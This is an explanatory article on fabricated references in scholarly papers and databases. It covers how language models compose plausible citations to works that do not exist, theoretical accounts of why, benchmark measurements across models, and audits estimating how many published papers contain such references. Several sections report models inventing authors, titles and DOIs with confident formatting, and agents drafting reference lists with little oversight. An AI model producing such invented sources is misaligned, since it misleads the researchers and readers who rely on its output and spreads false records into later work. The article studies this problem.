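# Fabricated citations in scholarly databases and AI training data

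## What a fabricated reference is and how scholarly databases work

A fabricated reference is an entry in a paper's list of sources that describes a work nobody ever published. It has the usual parts (authors, a title, a journal or conference, a year, often an identifier) and looks like the other entries in the list. Such entries existed before AI chatbots, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, appear to have made them far more common, because a model can compose a plausible reference as easily as any other sentence. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one biomedical paper in 277 now contains fabricated references.

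A reference is an entry in a paper's reference list, and a citation is the link from that paper to the work it cites. Databases count citations, and universities and funders often use them to judge researchers. News coverage mixes the two terms, so "hallucinated citation", "ghost reference" and "phantom citation" usually mean a fabricated reference. They sometimes mean something milder, as in the following case.

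### The Cabanac case

Early in 2026, Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic literature, alerted Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Cabanac is a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers. His work has little to do with dentistry, and he did not recognise the reference as his own. Naddaf and Quill describe the case in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (2026), a feature in *Nature*.

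*Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (2026), the citing paper by Duane, Ashley and Larkin, tested whether ChatGPT could replace a spreadsheet for estimating a dental practice's carbon emissions. Its eleventh reference listed "Tortured phrases: a dubious writing style emerging in science" as a 2021 *Nature* article by Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov. This closely resembled a real paper by the three, *Tortured phrases* (2021), which collected bizarre paraphrases from journal papers, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. But the real paper was a preprint, posted publicly without peer review, and they never published it in *Nature* or any other journal. Its full title has a second half that the dental paper left out. The reference's DOI, a permanent identifier that should lead to the cited work, did not lead to the preprint.

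Cabanac reported the reference in January on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers. Brett Duane of Trinity College Dublin, one of the dental paper's authors, told *Nature* that ChatGPT had helped to identify possible references and that the team had reviewed and verified all of them. He called this one "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" that had slipped in during drafting, and said it did not affect the paper's conclusions. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that every reference was verified, since anyone who followed the DOI would have seen that something was wrong. Duane and colleagues also knew that ChatGPT can invent sources, because they warn about it one paragraph above the faulty reference. In March the journal corrected the entry to cite the preprint.

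### Errors, fabrications and chimeras

Cabanac immediately suspected a hallucination, and a language model did supply the entry. But it was strictly a reference error, meaning a wrong detail in a reference to a work that exists. The authors and the year are right, the title is half right, and the journal and the DOI are wrong. People made such mistakes long before chatbots. The research-ethics scholar Mohammad Hosseini told Naddaf and Quill that the usual ones are misspelt names and wrong years, journals or DOIs. The kind of error is separate from its cause, which often cannot be determined from the finished entry.

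Checking whether a reference can be corrected can help show whether it is fabricated. The dental journal could correct its entry because there was a real preprint to point to. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a reference that could not be corrected. A paper in a pharmaceutical-sciences journal cited an article attributed to Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn papers. Oransky never wrote the article, so changing the details would not lead to it. Calling a reference fabricated implies nothing about intent, since an author may have included it in good faith.

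Many fabricated references are chimeric. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) defines a chimeric reference as one whose elements are each plausible and partly drawn from real publications, but together describe a publication that does not exist. Naddaf and Quill examine a reference that credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider publishes on single-session interventions, and the other two have written papers with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, the page range is plausible for the volume, and the DOI starts the way that journal's DOIs start.

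The distinction between a chimeric reference and a badly garbled real one is partly a matter of judgement. One entry that İlter examined had the correct identifier for a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but an invented author list and extra words in the title. İlter counted it as fabricated, though by the repair test it could be classed as an error, since the identifier leads to the real paper. Four other entries altered the title or an author's name of an identifiable work, and İlter counted those as errors. These choices matter because the total is small. İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, and including those four would make it 17.

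Large audits cannot weigh each entry like this, so they use a mechanical rule. The audit behind the one-in-277 figure classed a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of four databases, and as an error if the work appeared but the identifier was wrong, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The dental paper's entry would presumably have counted as an error. Such a rule depends on the databases being complete, but İlter found 19 real works missing from the indexes the audit software had searched. If a search cannot link an entry to any known work, "unmatched reference" is the safe term until someone looks further.

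The dental paper also cited the tortured-phrases preprint for the claim that ChatGPT has limits in sustainability assessments, for instance that it may overlook less-cited datasets. The preprint can't support that claim, because it is about strange wording in journal articles and Cabanac and colleagues finished it in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Correcting the reference to point to the right document would not fix this. Citing a real work for a claim it does not make is a separate problem from fabrication and has its own research literature. It matters here only because checking that every reference exists does not show whether any of them supports the text.

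### Identifiers, archives and indexes

After a paper is published, software reads its reference list, tries to match each entry to a known work, and records a citation when it finds a match.

This is easiest when the entry has a DOI, short for digital object identifier. A DOI consists of a prefix, a slash and a suffix, as in 10.1000/182, the example given in the DOI Foundation's *The Identifier*. Entering a working DOI in a browser leads to a page about the object, even if the publisher has moved it. The registration agency for most scholarly works is Crossref, a non-profit organisation with more than 23,000 members, mainly publishers. Crossref assigns the prefix and the member chooses the suffix, according to its community director (Korzec, in *Scholarly records in Crossref*). Because many DOIs share a prefix, the first half of a DOI is easy to imitate. A paper full of fabricated references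 can also have a valid DOI, since a DOI, as Korzec stresses, is not a mark of quality.

Crossref members also deposit descriptions of their publications, which often include the reference lists. Crossref automatically adds missing identifiers for the cited works if it can find a match, according to *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025), and services such as OpenAlex and Dimensions reuse the data. Crossref's *Finding sneaked references in the scholarly literature* reports that thousands of tools, systems and researchers use the data downstream. Members promise to register accurate information, but an accurate copy of a reference list includes any false entries in the original.

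A preprint server is a website that posts papers before peer review, or without it. The best known is arXiv, which is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science. A paper there is public and searchable long before a journal decides whether to publish it.

PubMed, a free service of the US National Library of Medicine, is an index of more than 37 million biomedical records and abstracts, but it holds no full articles. The library keeps full texts in a separate archive, PubMed Central. Auditors who want to read reference lists by machine use that archive. This is why the one-in-277 figure is about papers indexed in PubMed, although the audit, according to CIDRAP, scanned the open-access part of PubMed Central.

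Scopus and Web of Science are the two big subscription indexes, and institutions have long relied on them for citation counts. The publisher Elsevier owns Scopus, which has more than 100 million records and over 2 billion cited references, according to its *Overview of Scopus Custom Data*. According to *20 years of Scopus*, an advisory board of researchers decides what the index includes. Web of Science, owned by the analytics company Clarivate, is also selective. Both mostly select whole journals and other publications, so this offers little protection against one bad reference in an otherwise respectable article.

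OpenAlex is a free alternative to Scopus and Web of Science, run by a non-profit organisation. It opened in 2022 and by its own count now holds more than 477 million works. Its two most important sources are Crossref and Microsoft Academic Graph, an older Microsoft database, and it adds material from web crawls. Some institutions have announced that they are adopting it in place of Scopus and Web of Science (see the review *OpenAlex*, 2025). Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a free AI search tool that covers more than 200 million papers gathered from publishers, data providers and websites (UBC Wiki, *Semantic Scholar*).

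Google Scholar relies the least on human selection. Its crawlers, programs that visit websites and fetch files, collect papers from publishers, university repositories and the open web, and it extracts the bibliographic details and citations automatically. Researchers can ask for an email whenever a new paper cites them. In Cabanac's case, the software evidently matched the reference to his work even though the journal and DOI were wrong. According to its *Search Help*, Google Scholar adds new papers several times a week but takes six to nine months, or a year or more, to update existing records, so mistakes can persist. It also creates citation-only records for works it has found only in other papers' references, and a fabricated reference can produce such a record.

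### Training and retrieval

A language model can meet a fabricated reference in two ways.

The first is training. A model learns from a body of text called the training corpus, which for large models includes a great deal of the public web, along with books and scientific papers. The training software gives the model a stretch of this text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. When the finished model writes a reference unaided, it has no catalogue of papers to consult and relies on parameters that make some sequences of names, title words and journals more likely than others.

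The second is retrieval, which happens while the model is answering. Software searches the web or a scholarly database and adds the documents it finds to the text the model reads before it replies. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay observes that academic tools of this type, such as Elicit and Scopus AI, largely solved the problem of invented references, and that the small errors that remain mostly come from faulty database records. Tay is warier of general web search because it can return fabricated references that are already on the web.

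Retrieval and training differ in how soon a false record can affect a model's answers and how far that effect can be undone. A false record on a web page can affect a retrieved answer as soon as a search engine has indexed the page, and it stops doing so when the page disappears from the results. Training is slower because the page has to be in the corpus when developers assemble it, and only models trained on that corpus can learn from it. Deleting the page later does not remove what a model has already learned. Duane's explanation, as *Nature* quotes it, does not establish whether ChatGPT produced the *Nature* version of the preprint from its parameters or garbled something it had found by searching.

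### From a model's output to later models

The process begins when a language model makes up a reference and an author puts it in a manuscript. If no author, moderator, editor or reviewer looks the work up, the entry becomes part of a public paper. The publisher may then deposit the reference list with Crossref, or a crawler may collect it, and databases try to match the entry to a known work. They may link it to the wrong work, leave it unlinked, or create a citation-only record for it. A later author can copy the entry from that record or from the first paper without using a language model, and then two papers cite the same non-existent work. The reference is now on several pages that a crawler could collect for training data or a search could return to a model while it is writing an answer. If a model then repeats the reference to another author, the process starts again.

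An entry can drop out at any of these points. The one in the dental paper went from ChatGPT's suggestion through the journal and into Google Scholar. It stopped there because it named a living researcher who had alerts switched on and recognized the reference as fake. A reference with invented authors wouldn't trigger such an alert.

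## How language models produce references to works that do not exist

A language model writes a reference the same way it writes any other text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one, usually among the most probable, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats until the reference is complete.

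### Completing an entry from memory

One example is the reference to Schleider, Abel and Weisz that Naddaf and Quill examined. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced it in an experiment that Linardon, Jarman and colleagues describe in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025). Nobody has published the model's probabilities for this entry, so the following account is a reconstruction.

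Schleider's name often appears near the topic of single-session therapy, so a model is likely to begin a reference on that topic with it. The names of Schleider's real co-authors then become more likely. The title, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", combines words from their real titles with a stock ending for review articles. That ending makes a review journal likely, and the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* is an obvious one. The journal and year in turn make the matching volume, a normal page range and the usual start of the journal's DOIs likely. But the last digits of the DOI follow no pattern that a model could work out from the title or the authors, and the DOI GPT-4o wrote does not resolve.

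Each step is reasonable given the text so far, but that text soon consists of the model's own output, and no later step compares the whole reference with a real publication. A dead DOI is easier for a reader to catch than one that leads to the wrong article. Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references in the experiment, 12 were dead and 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A reader who only checked that the links worked would have missed those 21.

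The rigid format of references helps false ones look real. Every reference has the same parts in the same order, so a model learns the pattern from a huge number of examples and rarely gets it wrong, even when the content is false. In ordinary prose, a model can also express doubt by writing that some studies suggest a link, but a reference list has no customary way to say that the third author is probably Weisz.

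Fabricated references also resemble real ones in their statistical properties. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening parts of 166 machine-learning papers, with the references removed, and asked it to suggest a work for each citation. About 64% of its suggestions matched a record in Semantic Scholar. The rest had title lengths and publication years distributed much like those of the papers' real references, and the resemblance was closer than for the suggestions that existed. The existing works were mostly famous papers, with a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the real references. Where GPT-4 suggested a non-existent work, the paper originally cited there tended to have few citations.

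### Facts that appear once in training

This explains how false entries arise, but not how often. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower limit on how often a model gets one kind of fact wrong. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as an example. Nothing about a person's name gives away the date, so a model can only get it right reliably if the training corpus contains it. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear exactly once. Then a base model, which has been trained on the corpus but not yet tuned into an assistant, should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning relies on an estimator by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species that turned up only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is also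 about a fifth. The share of facts seen once therefore indicates how much the corpus lacks altogether. A base model still tends to produce a date for the missing birthdays, because it imitates text in which people state dates.

The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are false, and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. E<sub>c</sub> is the set of wrong answers to a question c, which has 364 members if the question asks for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the model with the training data on the total probability of the responses that the model gives a probability above a certain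 threshold.

The correction terms can be large. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the limit for birthdays is only 7.7% with a million training examples, but 18.9% with a billion.

The proof uses the language model to build a sorter, which labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above the threshold and false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the sorter's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements, minus corrections like those above. When facts have no pattern and the corpus lacks them, the sorter has no basis for telling true statements from false ones, so the model must also produce errors.

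The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, random and independent of all the others, with only one way of writing it, and that the training data contains no mistakes. Real corpora contain mistakes and different wordings of the same answer, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to make hallucination worse. Breaking the condition on δ, however, can remove the floor. They argue that δ is small in base models, because the standard training objective penalises such a mismatch, but that later tuning can make it large. They say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. For example, a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates.

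References only partly fit these assumptions. The end of a DOI is about as arbitrary as a birthday, but a volume number follows from the journal and year, and authors tend to write on particular topics. The theorem therefore gives no fabrication rate for references, though it suggests that errors should be more common in the arbitrary parts and in works the corpus rarely mentions. It also doesn't determine how often a corpus must repeat a work before a model recalls it, which has to be measured. An earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), opens with the example of non-existent article titles. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption, this version's bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is too large relative to the number of statements it leaves out. Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*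 (2025), tried treating the bound as an equation and found that the coefficients varied a lot between models and datasets. The bound is therefore better suited to explaining why some error persists than to predicting how much.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Tuning could teach a model to abstain when it has no good answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing. A developer who optimises for the score therefore ends up with a model that guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave at most partial credit.

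"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9 the deduction is nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. The paper supports this proposal by reasoning about incentives. It does not compare models trained with and without this deduction.

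Requests for references often add the same pressure. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models questions without mentioning sources, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Naser concludes that the request causes the fabrication. That seems right, but asking a model to draft a literature review is also a request for references.

### Measurements of 2025 models

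In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews, each in a fresh session. For each of three psychiatric disorders, they requested one general review and one on digital treatments. They specified about 2,000 words and at least 20 references per review, preferably from the previous ten years. The reviews contained 176 references. The researchers searched for each one in Google Scholar and, if they couldn't find it there, in other databases and finally in the journal issue where it should have appeared. They found that 35 references (19.9%) were fabricated. Of the 141 real ones, 64 had errors, most often in the DOI.

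GPT-4o fabricated 4 of 68 references for major depressive disorder, which has an enormous literature, compared with 17 of 60 for binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 for body dysmorphic disorder. This pattern would be expected if models recall mainly what their training text repeats. Narrowing the topic had a less consistent effect. It raised the rate for binge eating disorder from 17% to 46%, but for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher rate. Each prompt produced only one review, so a second run could easily change these smaller comparisons.

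Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a far bigger test in *GHOSTCITE*. They asked 13 models from 13 developers, nearly all released in 2025, for references in 40 fields of computer science. They requested 375,440 references and extracted 331,809 from the replies. Their software searched for each title in databases and on the web, and they counted a reference as fabricated if it found no close match. Half of the extracted references had no close match. The rate ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's, with OpenAI's GPT-5 at 51%. Hand checks of 400 references counted as fabricated confirmed 392. The software compared only titles, so it did not detect references that paired a real title with invented authors.

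Recent references were the most likely to be fabricated. The share was 28% among references dated 2000 and 99% among those dated 2025. A model cannot recall a paper published after its training data ends, and a paper from shortly before that point has had little time to be mentioned in other texts. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, real references came back far more consistently than invented ones. The titles that recurred most were those of famous papers, such as the one on U-Net, a widely used method for analysing medical images.

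We can infer little from these rates about ordinary writing. The prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and ruled out an empty list, so a model that could recall only six suitable papers had to invent the rest or break the instructions. Someone drafting a paper more often wants support for a particular sentence and can accept that there is none. Xu and colleagues call their figures a controlled baseline.

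In Naser's benchmark, GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, had the lowest rate of unmatched references (11%), perhaps partly because it gave about half as many references as most of the other models did for the same prompts. Results depend heavily on the set-up, and the two benchmarks used different prompts and databases, so this result does not show that the smaller model is better than GPT-5. In both benchmarks, models did worse with recent works. In Naser's, asking for "recent and influential" references instead of "seminal and foundational" ones raised the rate of unmatched references for all ten models, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

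### 2026 models, with and without search

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, used a task closer to drafting. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked models, the newest from May 2026, to supply it without web search. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the responses were fabricated. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every detail the researchers checked. A real paper on the wrong subject would have counted as real, so the fabrication figures do not include references that were merely irrelevant.

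When the models named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. This may be because writers often shorten an author list to the first author's name and "et al.", which gives a model many more chances to learn that name than the others.

In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was itself fabricated. The models hardly ever reproduced it. When they fabricated a reference, it was generally a different one, which suggests that they were composing new references rather than copying.

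Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the answers it gave were fabricated. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% and almost never declined. Current models can thus say "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues would hope, but Opus 4.8 did not do so every time it lacked a correct answer. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3% of the time.

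Some results for 2026 models are better. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives more verifiable references when it reasons more before answering. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), ChatGPT Pro 5.5 suggested 44 papers for a physics literature review. A human expert had also chosen four of them, and the other 40 references had no errors. Models from mid-2025 had made many mistakes in the same kind of test. This was only one project, so it cannot establish an error rate.

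Outright invention is uncommon when language models can search, but errors in the details remain. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for complete entries in BibTeX, a standard format for reference data. The models fabricated only 1.8% of the fields, but just 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. The errors were mostly missing or partly wrong fields. Accuracy per field fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though the models almost always searched for the recent ones. Because every prompt named a real paper, the test could not measure how often models with search invent a paper when none is named.

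Xu and colleagues tried search in open-ended requests and found no consistent benefit. GPT-5's fabrication rate rose from 43% to 59% with search. But the researchers turned search on through an intermediary service, and they warn that this may not have activated the developers' own search tools, so I would give this comparison little weight.

### Letting code insert the reference

A model that has found the right web page still writes the entry token by token, and can still get it wrong. Academic search tools avoid this by never letting the model write the entry. Tay describes one common design:

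1. The tool searches a database of papers and attaches a unique identifier to each record or passage it retrieves.
2. The model drafts an answer from this material and marks each claim with an identifier, without writing any authors, titles or DOIs.
3. Ordinary code checks that every identifier in the draft belongs to something the search returned. If one does not, the tool can have the model try again.
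4. Code replaces each identifier with the stored reference.

A model can still invent an identifier, but the third step catches it. The design requires a bounded collection with a stored record for every item. A chatbot that searches the open web has no such collection, so it can't easily do the same.

In a later article for the library of Singapore Management University, Tay tested 100 references, 50 each from the tools Consensus and Undermind. A reference checker confidently matched 93, 14 of them with small errors such as a different year. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay checked them by hand and found that all were real works with defective records, such as a title missing its first word. Tay calls the test small and informal. If the 100 were a random sample, finding no fabrications would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The stronger reason to trust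 these tools is that their design gives the model no opportunity to make up a reference, although it does not protect against false records in the database.

Stored records also help general models. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the three models revise their entries against records fetched by code, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Some errors remained, partly because the models still wrote the final version.

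### Why fabrication could rise while models improve

The number of fabricated references in papers depends on how often models invent them and how many references authors take from models without checking, so it can rise even if models invent them less often. Use of models has grown. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of writing with a language model. Authors also especially need recent literature, where models do worst. Even authors who don't ask for references can end up with fabricated ones. Naddaf and Quill note that a model asked only to format a reference list may reword titles, change DOIs or add entries.

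Xu and colleagues found that invalid references in the conference papers they examined became markedly more common only in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out. They suggest that early chatbots did limited damage and that the change came with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and can draft whole sections, including references, with little human oversight. Their evidence is the timing, which they say does not establish a cause.

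In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that 2025 systems gave as sources. They counted an address as invented if it was dead and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of it. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, against 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Of the two agents, Google's invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models had, so working as an agent does not in itself make a system less reliable.

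The number of sources an answer cites may matter more than the proportion that are invented. Google's agent gave about 113 addresses per report, roughly 15 of them invented, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search averaged less than one invented address per answer. A person might well check a handful of sources but not a hundred. These were web addresses rather than scholarly references, though, and nobody has shown that agents produced the false entries in the conference papers. Showing that would require knowing which tool supplied each entry, which published reference lists do not record.

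## How many published papers contain fabricated references

Auditors of published papers check only whether each cited work exists. For papers from 2025, their estimates of how many contain fabricated references range from 1 in 458 to at least 1 in 20. Some fields and publishers are worse affected than others, but much of this spread comes from differences in the auditors' methods.

Some audits measure the share of references that are fabricated, while others measure the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, which can cause confusion. If every paper has 40 references and one reference in a thousand is fabricated, up to 4% of papers are affected.

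### Measuring the rise since ChatGPT

The largest estimate comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. The papers were preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science), plus a random tenth of the journal articles in PubMed Central's open-access collection.

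The researchers searched for each title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found matches for 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that did not refer to academic works, such as news articles, and re-extracted titles that the software had parsed badly. After a second search, 1.54% of references still had no match. The researchers looked these up in Google Scholar and counted any they still could not find as unmatched.

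Many unmatched references are real. The title may be garbled, or the work may have appeared in a small journal that the databases don't cover. Zhao and colleagues do not try to decide which individual references are fabricated. They assume that ordinary errors have stayed about as common as they were before ChatGPT, and treat any rise above that level as fabrication. This rise is the excess rate, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate with a regression:

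$$U_{ivt} = \alpha + \sum_{s \neq t_0} \varepsilon_s \, \mathbf{1}\{t = s\} + \gamma_v + \eta_{ivt}$$

U is 1 if reference i is unmatched and 0 if it is matched. t is the month, and v is the journal or conference that the reference names. The baseline month, t<sub>0</sub>, is November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The coefficient ε<sub>s</sub> is the excess rate, which is how much more likely a reference is to be unmatched in month s than in the baseline month. The term γ<sub>v</sub> gives each venue its own constant, because some venues are always harder to find in databases. Without it, the excess rate would rise if authors merely began citing obscure journals more often. The last term, η, is the remaining variation.

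For August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv (3,353 references), 0.21% on bioRxiv (478), 1.91% on SSRN (767) and 0.27% in PubMed Central (8,140). The counts in parentheses are fabricated references, calculated by multiplying each rate by the number of references that month. The PubMed Central count appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample, and it makes up almost two-thirds of the total.

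Zhao and colleagues' headline estimate is 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Their data end in August, so they fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts to project the last four months.

The excess rate also gives the probability that an unmatched reference is fabricated:

$$p = \frac{e}{e + u}$$

Here e is the excess rate and u is the share of references that were unmatched before ChatGPT. The supplement plots u for arXiv without printing a value. The plot's scale runs from 0.2% to 0.7%, and e is 0.39 points at the end, so u is plausibly about 0.3%. That gives p = 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.3), or about 57%. If u were 0.25%, p would be 61%, and if u were 0.35%, p would be 53%. So probably only a little over half of the unmatched references on arXiv in August 2025 were fabricated.

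Eight students tested these probabilities by searching the internet, without language models, for 100 unmatched references per dataset from the third quarter of 2025. In all four datasets, the formula's result fell within the 95% confidence interval of the share that the students judged non-existent. With 100 references, the interval extends up to ten percentage points either way, so the test confirms only the rough size of the estimates.

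The hand check also helps with a possible bias from indexing delays. Databases had about three years to index the works that papers cited in 2022, but only months to index the newest works cited in August 2025, so the unmatched rate could rise without any fabrication. If that had happened on a large scale, the students should have found many more real papers than the formula predicts.

Other choices lower the estimate. The search compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors counted as a match. It also accepted works that Google Scholar listed only because at least three other papers cited them, so a fabricated reference repeated in that many papers would have counted as real. Zhao and colleagues also excluded the 18.2% of references that had no title.

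SSRN's rate is about five times arXiv's. The researchers could not download SSRN's papers in bulk, so they used the reference lists deposited with Crossref, which exist for 421,698 of 738,379 manuscripts. SSRN has also taken in many papers from outside the social sciences, partly through arrangements with journals, but the rise still appeared when the sample was restricted to social science. Within arXiv, computer science had higher rates than physics or mathematics.

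In most affected papers, only a small share of the references were unmatched. The share of PubMed Central papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points over the period, compared with only 0.018 points for papers with at least half unmatched. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that a few worthless papers do not account for the problem.

### The *Lancet* audit

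The one-in-277 figure comes from a research letter that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They scanned 2,471,758 papers that entered PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, but the team checked only the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each record. This left out the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026).

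For each remaining reference, software fetched the record for its identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. A reference was suspicious if it named one article but had another's identifier. The team used AI to help filter out harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles, and counted the remaining references as fabricated if none of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar listed the cited article.

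The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the seven weeks of 2026 that the audit covered. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. That rate stayed flat throughout 2023 and began to climb steeply in mid-2024, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

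Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. About nine in ten affected papers had only one or two. But in a 2025 paper on a surgical technique for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. CIDRAP reports that each of the 18 fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists.

The rate also varied by publisher. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the cases were disproportionately in large open-access journals, and the team reports on its website that one publisher had more than fourteen times the rate of the most selective journals. Topaz declined to name the publisher because raw rates don't account for the number and type of papers each publisher has in PubMed.

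The software was right about 91% of the references it called fabricated (its precision), but the share of all fabricated references that it caught (its recall) is unknown. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists the unknown recall among the audit's stated limitations. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at the evidence-review organisation Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated its approach on 500 records but had left out many details of the method.

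### Two estimates for the same archive

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the *Lancet* audit with the study by Zhao and colleagues, noting that each covers about 2.5 million papers and shows an increase in fabricated references. Both studies include PubMed Central, but their results for it differ by a factor of about twenty.

Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, so this is 0.013% of the references checked. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for August 2025. The gap would probably be wider if both figures were for August, since the rate was still rising.

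The most likely explanation is the requirement for a PubMed identifier. A work that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the *Lancet* sample only if it carried another paper's identifier, which does happen. In the experiment by Linardon and colleagues, most of the DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references led to real but unrelated articles, and software that converts DOIs into PubMed identifiers would have given those references an identifier. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's article suggests that matching software at publishers or at PubMed Central attached most of these identifiers. But a fabricated reference with a dead DOI or no DOI would usually have ended up in the 23% that nobody checked.

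That 23% could explain the gap. PubMed Central papers have about 51 references each, so Zhao's rate implies roughly 1,370 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, while the *Lancet* audit found about 50. The audit excluded about 115,000 references per 10,000 papers, and these would contain the missing 1,320 if slightly more than 1% of them were fabricated. That rate is plausible because the excluded references include those that no database could identify.

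Low recall could also account for some of the gap. The filters that removed harmless mismatches may have removed fabrications too, especially those with titles very similar to a real paper's. Zhao's search is less likely to be the source of the error, because a hand check of 100 unmatched references from PubMed Central found about the expected share to be non-existent. A direct test would be to run Zhao's search separately on references with and without PubMed identifiers, which neither team has reported doing.

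Until someone does this, the one-in-277 figure is best treated as a minimum for open-access biomedical papers, because it includes only those with a fabricated reference that happens to carry another paper's identifier. The twelvefold rise is more informative than the figure itself, provided that publishers and PubMed Central attached identifiers in much the same way throughout.

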